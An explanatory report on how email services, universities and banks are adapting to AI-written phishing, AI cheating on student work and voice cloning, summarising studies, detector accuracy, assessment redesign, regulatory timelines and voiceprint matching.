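AI could also make phishing more effective by tailoring it to each reader, which used to take a person a lot of time. Fred Heiding and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), using an automated tool that searched for information about each target and wrote an email based on it. Of the recipients, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56% when a person helped the AI and 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

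The trial had only 101 participants in four groups, so one person's click moved a group's result by about four percentage points. The gap between tailored and ordinary emails is too large to be due to chance, but 54% is a very rough estimate. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* attributes the same 54% and 12% to a 2025 Microsoft report, but the figures appear to come from this trial, not a second one.

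A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its regular security training. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote a message, using small open-weight models on a single graphics chip.

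| Type of email | Emails sent | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

AI made no difference to generic phishing. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) had also found AI and human emails about equally effective when they seemed to come from inside the recipient's organisation. Personalisation did make a difference, and people were still clearly better at it than these small models. But writing 100 emails by hand took nearly twelve hours, while the software needed about 45 seconds and three cents per email. The people with the most material online were less likely to click, apparently because the models turned long profiles into vaguer emails.

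Czybik and colleagues exempted their emails from the university's spam filter, so the click rates measure only how people responded to messages that had already reached them. When they ran their emails through the filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949. That result is alarming, but a link check had nothing to find because the links led to a harmless training page, whereas real phishing links would have to lead to something malicious.

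Language models may be better filters. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), a later version of the Heiding trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly, with no false positives. This is promising, but 381 emails are far too few to judge a filter for mass use. Even if all of them had been legitimate, finding no false positives would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. Microsoft (2025) screens 5 billion emails a day, so even a tenth of that rate could mean around 4 million false positives daily.

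### Training people not to click

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, over eight months in 2023. The study randomly assigned them to five groups. After a click, four groups got different kinds of lesson, either static or interactive, and either general or about the specific email. The control group saw only an error page.

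Employees in the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The mandatory annual security course made no detectable difference, since employees who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had completed it long before.

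The result was poor partly because people ignored the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish lessons may already be more careful. An earlier 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees, which Ho and colleagues cite, found no benefit.

These trials counted clicks, which do not necessarily lead to break-ins. Czybik and colleagues recommend measures that limit the damage, such as requiring proof of identity beyond a password and giving each account access only to what its owner needs. These measures work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email. They would not have stopped the payroll scam, in which the attacker did not need anyone's password.

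### From mass spam to compulsory authentication

Spam became a mass problem in the mid-1990s. By 1996 the American online services AOL and CompuServe were in court with Cyber Promotions, a company that sent bulk advertising to their subscribers. Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, traces the first papers on statistical filtering to a 1998 conference, but the method became popular only after his essay in August 2002. He told Haskins in an interview that he had merely found a variant that "worked well and was easy to implement".

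The US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003, and it took effect on 1 January 2004. The law bans false sender information and misleading subject lines in commercial email and requires a way to opt out. It does not require the recipient's prior consent, and criminals who hide their identity have little reason to obey it. Graham wrote in 2002 that stricter laws might not reduce the amount of spam sent but could help filters, because the legal notices in compliant messages are easy to recognise.

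Authentication took much longer. SPF and DKIM date from the 2000s, and a group of email companies published DMARC in 2012. All three were voluntary for years, and senders had a weak incentive to adopt them because setup takes the sender time while much of the benefit goes to recipients. Mail services also could not reject all unauthenticated mail, because much of it was legitimate.

Large mail services eventually forced senders to authenticate their mail. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, the company began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders, which Google defines as those that send 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. From February 2024 these senders had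 to authenticate their mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. They also had to keep their spam rate below 0.3%, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*.

Google introduced the penalties gradually. At first it returned temporary errors on a small portion of the offending mail so that honest senders could find their mistakes. In April 2024 it began rejecting messages. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes stricter enforcement from November 2025. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer email addresses in May 2025.

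Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's finding that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in the first year, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or DMARC in the first sixty days of that year, which was very fast after more than a decade of voluntary adoption. But the figures measure authentication, not fraud. Some of the missing messages were probably attempts to impersonate other domains, while others were newsletters whose senders fixed their settings. A spammer can also register a domain and authenticate it properly, as the payroll scammer's correctly configured Slovak domain shows.

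### Why a few services can set the rules, and what escapes them

No central authority runs email, and anyone can set up a mail server. But so many people use Gmail, Yahoo or Outlook that a shop or charity needs these services to accept its messages. If they require authentication, nearly every serious bulk sender has to comply, and smaller mail services benefit without enforcing anything themselves. Attacks on the large services also reach so many users that the services can use one person's report to protect millions of others.

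Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware in 2023, or nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, according to Google figures reported by SiliconANGLE (2023). If the true share was exactly 99.9%, about 15 million unwanted messages still reached inboxes every day. The percentage is also a poor measure of how well Gmail stops targeted fraud, because crude mass messages make up most of the total.

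Cheap AI-generated text has not yet led to a visible surge in the phishing that Microsoft detects. Microsoft reports counting 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.6 billion in the second, excluding messages its filters missed. Its biggest recent success came from disrupting a criminal service, not from analyzing the wording of emails. In March 2026, it worked with Europol and others to disrupt Tycoon2FA, which rented phishing tools to criminals. Emails linked to the service fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026.

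Attackers are also using channels that email filters don't cover. By the end of June 2026, malicious calls through the workplace app Microsoft Teams had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. Attackers seem to be shifting from email to Teams, but the Tycoon2FA operation can't be the main cause, because the calls had already increased about fivefold by the start of 2026.

Targeted fraud can also stay below the thresholds in the bulk-sender rules. The June payroll campaign was large, but it averaged fewer than two recipients per organisation, so no single organisation saw much of a pattern. Other criminals break into a real employee's account and write from there, so their messages pass authentication and benefit from the sender's good reputation. Many criminals do not need AI to make their emails look innocent. In the second quarter of 2026, around nine in ten business email compromise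 attempts opened with a generic message such as "Are you at your desk?" and asked for money only after the victim had replied. At that point the best defence is outside the mail service, where a payroll clerk can phone the executive on a known number or a bank can delay the payment.

### The adaptation dates

The main defences already existed when AI-written email appeared, so its dates differ from those for spam in general. Google and Yahoo did not design their 2024 rules specifically for AI, but the rules count as a response because they strengthened a check that AI-written text can't weaken. The rules are the companies' own conditions for delivering email, not law, but bulk senders have little choice but to follow them. It is still unclear when the first large harm occurred. Hao and colleagues documented mass use by April 2025, but not how much money victims lost *because* a model had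 written the email.

| Adaptation date | Mass spam | AI-written spam and phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled availability | Mid-1990s | November 2022, when ChatGPT could write ordinary-looking emails for anyone |
| First large documented harm | 1996, when bulk mail to AOL and CompuServe subscribers led to lawsuits | Not established |
| First institution-wide response | 1996, when AOL began blocking bulk mailers | February 2024, with the Google and Yahoo rules |
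| Binding duty or standard in force | January 2004 for the CAN-SPAM Act; February 2024 for compulsory authentication by bulk senders | February 2024, with rejections from April 2024 |

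## Detecting AI use in student work and changing how students are assessed

Schools have less to check than email services, which can judge a message by its server, signature and links. An essay comes from a real student through the official submission page, so often the school can check only the text, which is also what AI changes most.

### Why AI companies' controls do little here

A request for an essay looks the same whether or not the student is cheating, which gives a model no basis for refusing it. In July 2025 OpenAI added a "study mode" to ChatGPT that asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer, but students can turn it off at any time.

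Provider controls can help when everyone sits the same exam at the same time. During China's university entrance exam in June 2025, several Chinese companies stopped their chatbots from answering questions from photographs. Coursework has no fixed hours, so a similar block would have to last all term and would affect everyone else who uses the chatbot.

Universities are also increasingly providing AI tools. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 38% of UK undergraduates had AI tools from their institution, up from 9% two years earlier. The University of New South Wales announced new measures against AI cheating while expanding ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities, to 80,000 students, staff and researchers, according to iTnews' *UNSW reveals new measures to deal with AI cheating*.

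### How many students use AI

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank, surveys undergraduates every year. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reported that the share who used generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025. In the 2026 edition, which polled 1,054 full-time students in December 2025, the share was 94%.

Much of this use is not cheating. Of the students in the 2026 survey, 61% had asked AI to explain a concept and 49% had used it to summarise an article. A quarter had put AI-generated text into assessed work after editing it, and 12% had included AI text without editing it, up from 3% in 2024. Some courses allow or require students to use AI, so even the 12% figure is not a cheating rate.

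A UK survey from July 2026 found much lower use. Almost a third of students said they did not use AI in their studies, and most denied using it when it was forbidden, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). Wording may explain part of the gap, since HEPI's list of uses includes searching the internet with AI. Students may also be reluctant to admit breaking a rule, so surveys are a poor guide to forbidden use.

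Use is lower but rising fast among younger students. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), a report by the US research organisation RAND, found that the share of American middle school, high school and college students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. Middle and high school students drove the increase, according to MeriTalk's *AI use for homework jumps, schools urged to clarify rules* (2026), which gives the sample size as 1,214. Two-thirds of the students thought greater use of AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking.

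In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers, nearly 60% said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat very or somewhat often, and 10% said they relied on chatbots for most or all of their own schoolwork (Small, 2026, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*). The 60% figure reflects how often teenagers believe their classmates cheat, which may be well above or below how often they do.

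### How a detector scores an essay

Many early detectors measured how predictable a text was. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and it tends to choose words with high probabilities. The detector runs the student's essay through a language model and records the probability of each word that the student used. It then combines them into a single number called perplexity:

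perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first word, *p*₂ that of the second word given the first, and so on for all *n* words. Suppose four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.08, which gives a perplexity of 1.9. A writer who chooses less predictable words, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05, gets a perplexity of 11.9. The detector flags essays whose perplexity is below some threshold. Some detectors also measure how much predictability varies from sentence to sentence, because people tend to vary more than models do.

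Newer commercial detectors rely more on classifiers, which are trained on large collections of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. Turnitin, which many universities already used to check for plagiarism, splits an essay into overlapping passages, scores them and reports what share of the text it classifies as AI-written. Unlike a plagiarism report, which shows the marker the source that the student copied, an AI score comes with no source, so the marker can't verify it and an innocent student can't easily disprove it.

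Paraphrasing changes the word choices that detectors rely on. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text*, built a model that rewords whole paragraphs. At a false positive rate of 1%, DetectGPT, a detector based on word probabilities, caught 70.3% of AI text before rewording and 4.6% after. Students can now get "humanizer" tools that do the same.

An AI company could make detection easier by hiding a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in its model's choice of words. OpenAI developed a text watermark for ChatGPT but acknowledged in 2024 that users could get around it by rewording the text with another model.

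When a student writes a draft, asks a chatbot to tighten it and then rewrites half of the result, it is unclear who wrote the essay. One course may allow this and another forbid it, so even a detector that measured the AI's share perfectly would not show whether the student had cheated. Detectors also examine only the wording. In HEPI's 2026 survey, 40% of students had used AI to suggest research ideas and 39% to structure their thoughts, and neither use necessarily leaves AI-written sentences in the essay.

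### What the tests of detectors found

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. Eighty-nine essays were flagged by at least one detector, and 18 by all seven. The same detectors were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Non-native writers tend to use a smaller range of words, which makes their writing more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

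Those detectors are now more than three years old, and the best detectors have improved a lot since. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of many lengths and genres. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, produced almost no false positives or false negatives, even on short passages and on text from a humanizer. It was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much more AI text. The open-source detector did far worse.

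Some detectors therefore work, at least in tests. But the researchers compared human passages with AI-generated ones, and much student work mixes the two. A university also can't assume that its detector performs as well as the best one tested.

Even a low error rate affects many students at a large university. Turnitin has said its false positive rate for whole documents is under 1%. If 10,000 honest students each submit one essay, a 1% rate would mean 100 false flags. If they each submit eight essays a year and the errors are independent, about 773 students would be flagged at least once (10,000 × (1 − 0.99⁸)).

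| False positive rate | Honest students flagged on one essay | Honest students flagged at least once in eight essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 80 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 393 |
| 1% | 100 | 773 |
| 9% | 900 | 5,297 |

The 9% is the rate OpenAI gave for its own detector, which it withdrew in July 2023 because of low accuracy. The figures in the last column are probably too high, because errors are unlikely to be independent. A student whose natural style resembles a model's may be flagged repeatedly, so fewer students would be accused, though some would be accused several times. Where many students cheat, most flags would be correct, but some honest students would still be flagged.

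Some of HEPI's respondents said they avoided certain words in case a detector flagged them, or worried constantly although they had never used AI for an assignment. Australian Catholic University dropped Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025 amid staff shortages and false positives, according to AcademicJobs' *AI Cheating Crackdown Australian Universities*. The broadcaster ABC reported that the university had dismissed about a quarter of its 2024 misconduct referrals.

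Regulators still do not trust AI detectors. England's university regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), published a study with the sector body Advance HE in November 2026. *Making AI work for students* (2026) concludes that detection tools do not identify AI use consistently and reliably. Josh Fleming, the regulator's director of strategy, said the software was not reliable enough for disciplinary decisions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. A detector as good as Pangram was in the 2025 test could still help a university decide which students to talk to, as long as the university doesn't treat the score as proof.

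### AI-written exam answers at the University of Reading

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) tested whether markers at the University of Reading could recognise AI writing, in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. They submitted GPT-4's answers to online exams in five psychology modules under the names of 33 fake students. Students took these exams at home without supervision, and the markers did not know about the experiment.

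The markers raised no concern about 94% of the AI submissions. The AI answers also scored, on average, about half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. A full boundary is the difference between, for example, a lower second-class and an upper second-class mark. The researchers estimated an 83.4% chance that a set of AI submissions on a module would outscore the same number of randomly chosen student submissions. Real students did better than the AI in one final-year module, and the researchers thought this might be due to the model's weakness at abstract reasoning.

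The test covered one subject at one university, so the 94% is not a general rate. It was hard for the AI in one respect, because the researchers left its text unedited, whereas a careful cheat would have revised it. The exams took place in 2023, and models have improved greatly since then, so AI's disadvantage in the final-year module may well have disappeared.

Some people are much better at spotting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, had five frequent users of language models judge 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or humanized. A university could train markers to look for the same signs, but could hardly have five people read every essay. Like the detector test, this study didn't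 test text written partly by a person and partly by AI.

### Misconduct figures and whether cheating rose

UK universities recorded 5.1 proven cases of AI misconduct per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before, according to The Guardian's *Revealed*. The newspaper sent freedom of information requests to 155 universities in 2025, and 131 provided some data. Over roughly the same period, proven plagiarism fell from 19 cases per 1,000 students to 15.2, and early figures pointed to a further fall to about 8.5.

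The number of proven cases is a poor measure of how many students cheat. The 12% of students who told HEPI they had put AI text directly into assessed work amount to 120 per 1,000, more than twenty times the rate of proven cases. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since HEPI asked what students had ever done and some had permission, but the gap is too wide to suggest that universities catch most offenders.

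Universities also record and punish cases differently. In 2023–24 Queen Mary University of London had 89 suspected cases, all of which led to penalties. The University of Glasgow had 130 suspected cases and had imposed 78 penalties, with investigations still open, according to Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities*. Other large universities reported only a few. A rising total may reflect more cheating, greater suspicion among markers or better records.

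School exams in England, which students take at about 16 and 18, produce far fewer cases. *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), by the qualifications regulator Ofqual, reports 100 proven cases of AI plagiarism in summer 2025 and 85 the year before. That is about one case for every 14,000 students, roughly 70 times lower than the rate at universities, probably because most of the marks come from supervised papers. Phones and other communication devices accounted for 2,225 malpractice cases. AI plagiarism is still a problem in coursework. In one group of vocational qualifications, AI was involved in 320 of 420 plagiarism cases, according to FE Week (2026).

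Cheating was common long before ChatGPT. Newton (2018), in *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education*, reviewed surveys going back to 1978 and found that on average 3.5% of students admitted paying someone to do their work, rising to 15.7% in surveys from 2014 onwards. Newton and Essex (2023) found a similar rise in a review of online exams, from 30% of students admitting cheating before the pandemic to 55% during it. These averages come from small surveys that used different questions, so they give only a rough idea of the trend.

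The best direct comparison of cheating before and after ChatGPT came out is *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee, Pope and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed American high school students in both periods. The share who admitted cheating in some way stayed about the same. But the later survey took place in 2023, when far fewer students used AI than now.

More students may therefore have changed how they cheat than started cheating, as the fall in plagiarism also suggests. Even if the number of cheats has not risen, an unsupervised essay is now weaker evidence of what a student can do. Ghostwriters cost money and take days, and copied passages are easy to trace, but a chatbot can produce an original essay in a minute, often for free. Students in the OfS study said some classmates had used AI to finish assessments within minutes and received similar grades to those who did the work themselves.

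### Supervised exams and oral exams

A supervised written exam is the most familiar alternative. It shows that the right person answered the questions without help, but it can't test whether a student can research a subject for weeks or improve a draft. It also needs rooms and staff. With one supervisor for every 30 students, a two-hour exam for 200 students needs seven supervisors, for a total of 14 hours. Marking takes about as long as for an essay, or longer if the handwriting is bad.

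Disabled students may need extra time, a separate room or a computer without internet access, all of which add to the cost. Some also lose a useful aid, as the OfS study found that AI may particularly help students who are neurodivergent or disabled, or whose first language isn't English. Remote students have to travel or find a local exam centre. Supervising them by webcam avoids the journey, but few UK universities did this in 2024, when 78% ran remote exams and only 10% supervised them online, according to freedom of information requests by Phil Newton. 凤凰网's *高校AI作弊泛滥成灾！线上考试形同虚设，学位含金量大跳水* (2026) reports these figures from his paper for the think tank Policy Exchange. The paper calls for universities to stop unsupervised online exams at once.

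Even in supervised exams, students can cheat with smart glasses that show them answers. An expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) called a case in New Zealand "the tip of the iceberg" and thinks banning the glasses won't solve the problem. Supervisors can look for unusual glasses, as they already do for phones, but this will get harder as smart glasses start to look like ordinary ones.

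In an oral exam, or viva, the examiner can ask why the student chose a method or what would change if an assumption were false. A student who submitted a chatbot's essay without understanding it will struggle to answer. Giving 200 students a 20-minute exam each takes one examiner about 67 hours. Adding a second examiner makes the grading fairer but doubles the hours. If the oral replaces an essay that takes 20 minutes to mark, one examiner may spend no more time than before. If students take the oral as well as writing the essay, the university could examine a random tenth of the class in about seven hours. This might deter cheating, but it would check only those 20 students' grades.

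AI could reduce the cost further. In late 2025 Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, had a voice agent conduct oral exams with 36 students for about $15 in total. Most students found it more stressful than a written exam. Any oral exam can be unfair to students who stammer, are deaf or have severe anxiety, unless the university offers adjustments such as written questions or an interpreter. Remote students can take part by video, but software on their computers might feed them answers.

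Universities also use vivas to investigate students suspected of cheating. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of procedures at all 140 UK universities, found that universities increasingly rely on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. A nervous student who wrote the essay may still explain it badly, so a poor viva is weak evidence of misconduct. If the viva is part of every student's grade, the university doesn't have to prove who wrote the essay.

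### Version histories and tasks that allow AI

Word processors can record each change to a document and when it was made. A history that shows weeks of drafting supports a student's claim to have written an essay. If 2,000 words appeared in one second, the teacher has reason to ask the student about them. But a student can retype a chatbot's answer by hand, and software can imitate human typing. Checking the histories of 200 essays at five minutes each would take about 17 hours.

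Version histories work equally well for remote students, but they can mislead markers about disabled students who dictate their work or write it in a specialised program and paste it in. Some students may also object to the university watching how they write. The histories are therefore better suited to helping an accused student than to screening everyone.

A teacher can instead allow AI and grade what the student does with it. Students might criticise a chatbot's answer, or use AI to analyse data and defend their conclusions. This removes the need to police AI use and gives practice in a skill that 68% of HEPI's respondents considered essential, but it does not show what the student can do alone. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients under four teaching methods. Those who had AI support but no feedback from lecturers scored lowest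 and were the most confident.

Redesigning the task and its marking criteria takes the most staff time, and staff have to repeat it when models improve. A question that exposed a chatbot's mistakes last year may be easy for it now. Disabled students can keep their AI aids and remote students don't have to travel, but students who can pay for better models may have an advantage. A university can reduce that advantage by giving everyone the same tool.

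### Sydney's split between secure and open assessment

The University of Sydney combines these methods in what it calls a two-lane framework. Its *Navigating AI in Higher Education* defines secure assessments as supervised, in-person tasks, with or without AI, that confirm what each student has learned. Open assessments are unsupervised tasks that teach students to use AI responsibly. The university checks that each route through a degree has enough secure tasks to show that graduates have learned what the degree is meant to teach, rather than trying to secure every essay.

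Suppose a history degree has 24 courses. Securing every assignment against AI use would be very expensive and leave little room for research essays. The department could instead place supervised exams, presentations or vivas at a few important points and leave most other work open. A student could use AI for every open task but would still have to pass the secure ones. The approach fails if the secure tasks test only a small part of the degree, or if a student can fail them and still pass on open work.

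The split also needs a lot of planning. In 2025 Sydney asked its departments to sort every existing assessment into one of the two lanes and write an assessment plan for each degree. They were to redesign courses and assessments in 2026. Online programmes are especially difficult because the university considers remote supervision insecure. By 2027 all of them are likely to require in-person assessment, perhaps at exam centres or partner institutions, or during short residential stays. That may exclude some of the people online degrees are meant for, such as carers, people in remote areas and disabled students who can't travel.

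Critics in the newsletter needednowlt object that splitting assessment into secure and unsupervised lanes threatens equity and has limited validity. Fairness does depend on the adjustments a university offers in its secure lane. But leaving all assessment unsupervised is unfair to students who follow the rules, and the current alternative, relying on detectors and accusations, is especially hard on non-native writers.

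Other universities have copied the idea. The University of New England in Australia planned to introduce two lanes in the first trimester of 2026, and its *Assessment Architecture and TEQSA* explains that staff can't prohibit AI in the open lane. The University of Bath has a similar model, and Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) say in *Making AI work for students* that it has made the university's assessments more resilient.

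### Bans, guidance and the regulators

Schools' first response was to ban AI tools, but the bans were short-lived. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023, about five weeks after its release. The block couldn't affect students' own phones or home computers, and the school system reversed the policy in May.

In 2023 the UK exam boards' joint council told schools that submitting AI-generated work as one's own was malpractice. The same year, the Russell Group of leading UK universities agreed on principles that favoured teaching students to use AI. Neither step made it harder to cheat on unsupervised work.

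Professional bodies can move faster because they control their own exams. ACCA, a global accountancy body, introduced remote exams during the pandemic. In December 2025 it announced that it would end them from March 2026 in all but exceptional cases, because cheating had become too hard to prevent. The change came about three months after the announcement, but more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

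Australia's university regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), began with advice in *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), which was explicitly not prescriptive. By July 2024 every Australian university had given the agency an action plan, according to Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia*. In May 2025 TEQSA announced that it would take a "regulatory-led" approach from 2026, under which universities must show how they manage the risk from AI when they apply for registration or course approval.

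TEQSA considers it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty. Its *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) therefore offers three ways to redesign assessment. Universities can verify students' learning across a whole degree, verify it in each subject, or combine the two. Verifying it in each subject is simpler to organise but requires far more supervised work.

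TEQSA bases its demands on the Threshold Standards, which already require valid assessment and academic integrity. A discussion paper from February 2026 proposed changes to these standards that would also deal with AI, according to AcademicJobs' *Australian Threshold Standards Reform 2026*. In late November the government introduced a bill that would give TEQSA wider powers and raise its fines. The bill is not yet law, and *TEQSA reform legislation* (Norton, 2026) reports that submissions to a Senate inquiry are due on 15 January 2027.

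England's regulators moved more slowly. Ofqual (2024) set out its approach to AI in April of that year. Two years later, Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) explained how existing rules apply to AI and created no new ones. Ofqual had less reason to hurry because the exams it regulates were already mostly supervised.

The Office for Students (OfS) set out its approach in June 2025 in *Embracing innovation in higher education*, which warned that resisting AI would be only a temporary solution and would have significant costs. In November 2026 the regulator detailed for the first time how it expects universities to respond and urged them to consider in-person and closed-book exams, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). Universities that fail to prevent misuse could face fines. The OfS also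 acknowledged criticism that it had been slow to produce clear rules.

### Policies written and assessments changed

A university can publish an AI policy in a few weeks without changing any assignments. The OfS found that many institutions had policies, but students were often unsure what they allowed and staff usually couldn't tell whether a student had followed them. American schools have a similar problem. Education Week (2026) reported that two national surveys found teenagers weren't getting the guidance on AI they wanted.

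In HEPI's 2026 survey, 65% of students agreed that their institution had changed its assessments "a lot" in response to AI, up from 56% the year before, and only 11% disagreed. But students can't tell how secure the new assessments are, and "a lot" might mean anything from a new declaration form to a new exam.

Other evidence is less encouraging. In Newton's 2024 data, 70% of UK universities planned to keep their online assessments. Fleming and Harrison-Graves write that innovation has come mainly from individual staff and departments, with big gaps at the institutional level. Their study drew on conversations with more than 300 students and staff, so it can't show what share of assessments universities have changed.

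McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, says that most universities are trying to change assessment without a roadmap, with little money and with resistance from some of their own staff. Timetables also slow them down, because a department usually has to get a new assessment approved before the academic year begins, and some students are already partway through a degree under the old rules. Even Sydney, one of the leaders, allows two years in its plan for sorting and redesigning assessments, with online programmes following by 2027.

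### The adaptation dates

For student essays, the adaptation buffer ended on the day ChatGPT came out.

| Adaptation date | AI use in student work |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled availability | November 2022, when ChatGPT came out |
| First large documented harm | Academic year 2023–24, with 5.1 proven cases per 1,000 students at UK universities |
| First institution-wide response | January 2023 for New York City's ban, which lasted about four months; 2025 for Sydney's sorting of all its assessments |
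| Binding duty or standard in force | General duties to assess students validly predate AI; no AI-specific standard in Australia or for English universities by early December 2026 |

The date of the first harm is uncertain, because proven cases depend on how hard a university looks, and cheating has no obvious victim to report it. What counts as the first response is also open to interpretation. New York acted within weeks, but its ban did not affect homework done on a student's own device. If Sydney's reform is counted instead, the lag was more than two years, and the redesign itself did not start until 2026.

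## Voice cloning and banks' identity checks

Like universities that set unsupervised essays, banks that take instructions by phone can't see who is at the other end. Many accept the caller's voice as proof of identity. The American retirement firm TIAA introduced voice recognition in 2016, and its customers can use it to transfer funds, according to PLANADVISER. Cheap AI tools can now copy a voice from a short recording, so a matching voice is much weaker evidence of identity than it was in 2016.

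### How a bank recognises a caller

Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* describes a typical system. To enrol, a customer phones the bank, passes the usual identity check, agrees to be recorded and repeats the phrase "My voice is my password" until the system has at least three good samples. Software turns the samples into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that summarises features such as pitch and rhythm.

On later calls the customer enters their account details and says the phrase again. The software makes a second list of numbers from the new recording and calculates how similar the two lists are. One common measure is cosine similarity:

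similarity = (*a*₁ × *b*₁ + … + *a*ₙ × *b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* is the voiceprint, *b* is the list from the new call, and |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *a*. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match. Suppose the voiceprint is (2, 1, 2), though real systems use far longer lists. A call that produces (2, 1, 1) scores 0.95, and one that produces (2, −1, 1) scores 0.68. If the bank's threshold is 0.7, only the first caller passes the check.

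Customers sound different when they have a cold or a bad line, and some strangers sound alike, so any threshold locks out some customers and admits some impostors. Raising the threshold admits fewer impostors but locks out more customers. Researchers often report a system's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine callers it rejects equals the share of impostors it accepts. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024), which describes an entry to a research contest, reports equal error rates of 5.1% to 6.0% for six versions of its voice-matching software.

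The next table uses invented figures for a system with an equal error rate of 5%. A "perfect clone" is a copy that scores as well as the customer's own voice.

| Threshold | Customers locked out, of 10,000 | Impostors admitted using their own voice, of 100 | Impostors admitted using a perfect clone, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 99 |
| 0.7 | 500 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 1 | 80 |

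Voice checks can produce false positives, locking out genuine customers and causing them real inconvenience. *DRN-6199715*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, the UK body that settles complaints against banks, concerns a Santander customer whose voice the bank's system didn't recognise in April 2025. The system had recognised her the month before, and crackling on her landline was the likely cause of the failure. An adviser made her £300 transfer anyway, and Santander later gave her a security code to use instead of the voice check.

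### Why a clone passes

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, as the last column of the table shows. The score measures how close a voice is to the customer's, and cloning software is designed to get as close as possible. At a threshold of 0.8, the bank turns away a fifth of its customers and still admits 80 of the 100 clones. Real clones are imperfect, but a criminal can often try again with a better one.

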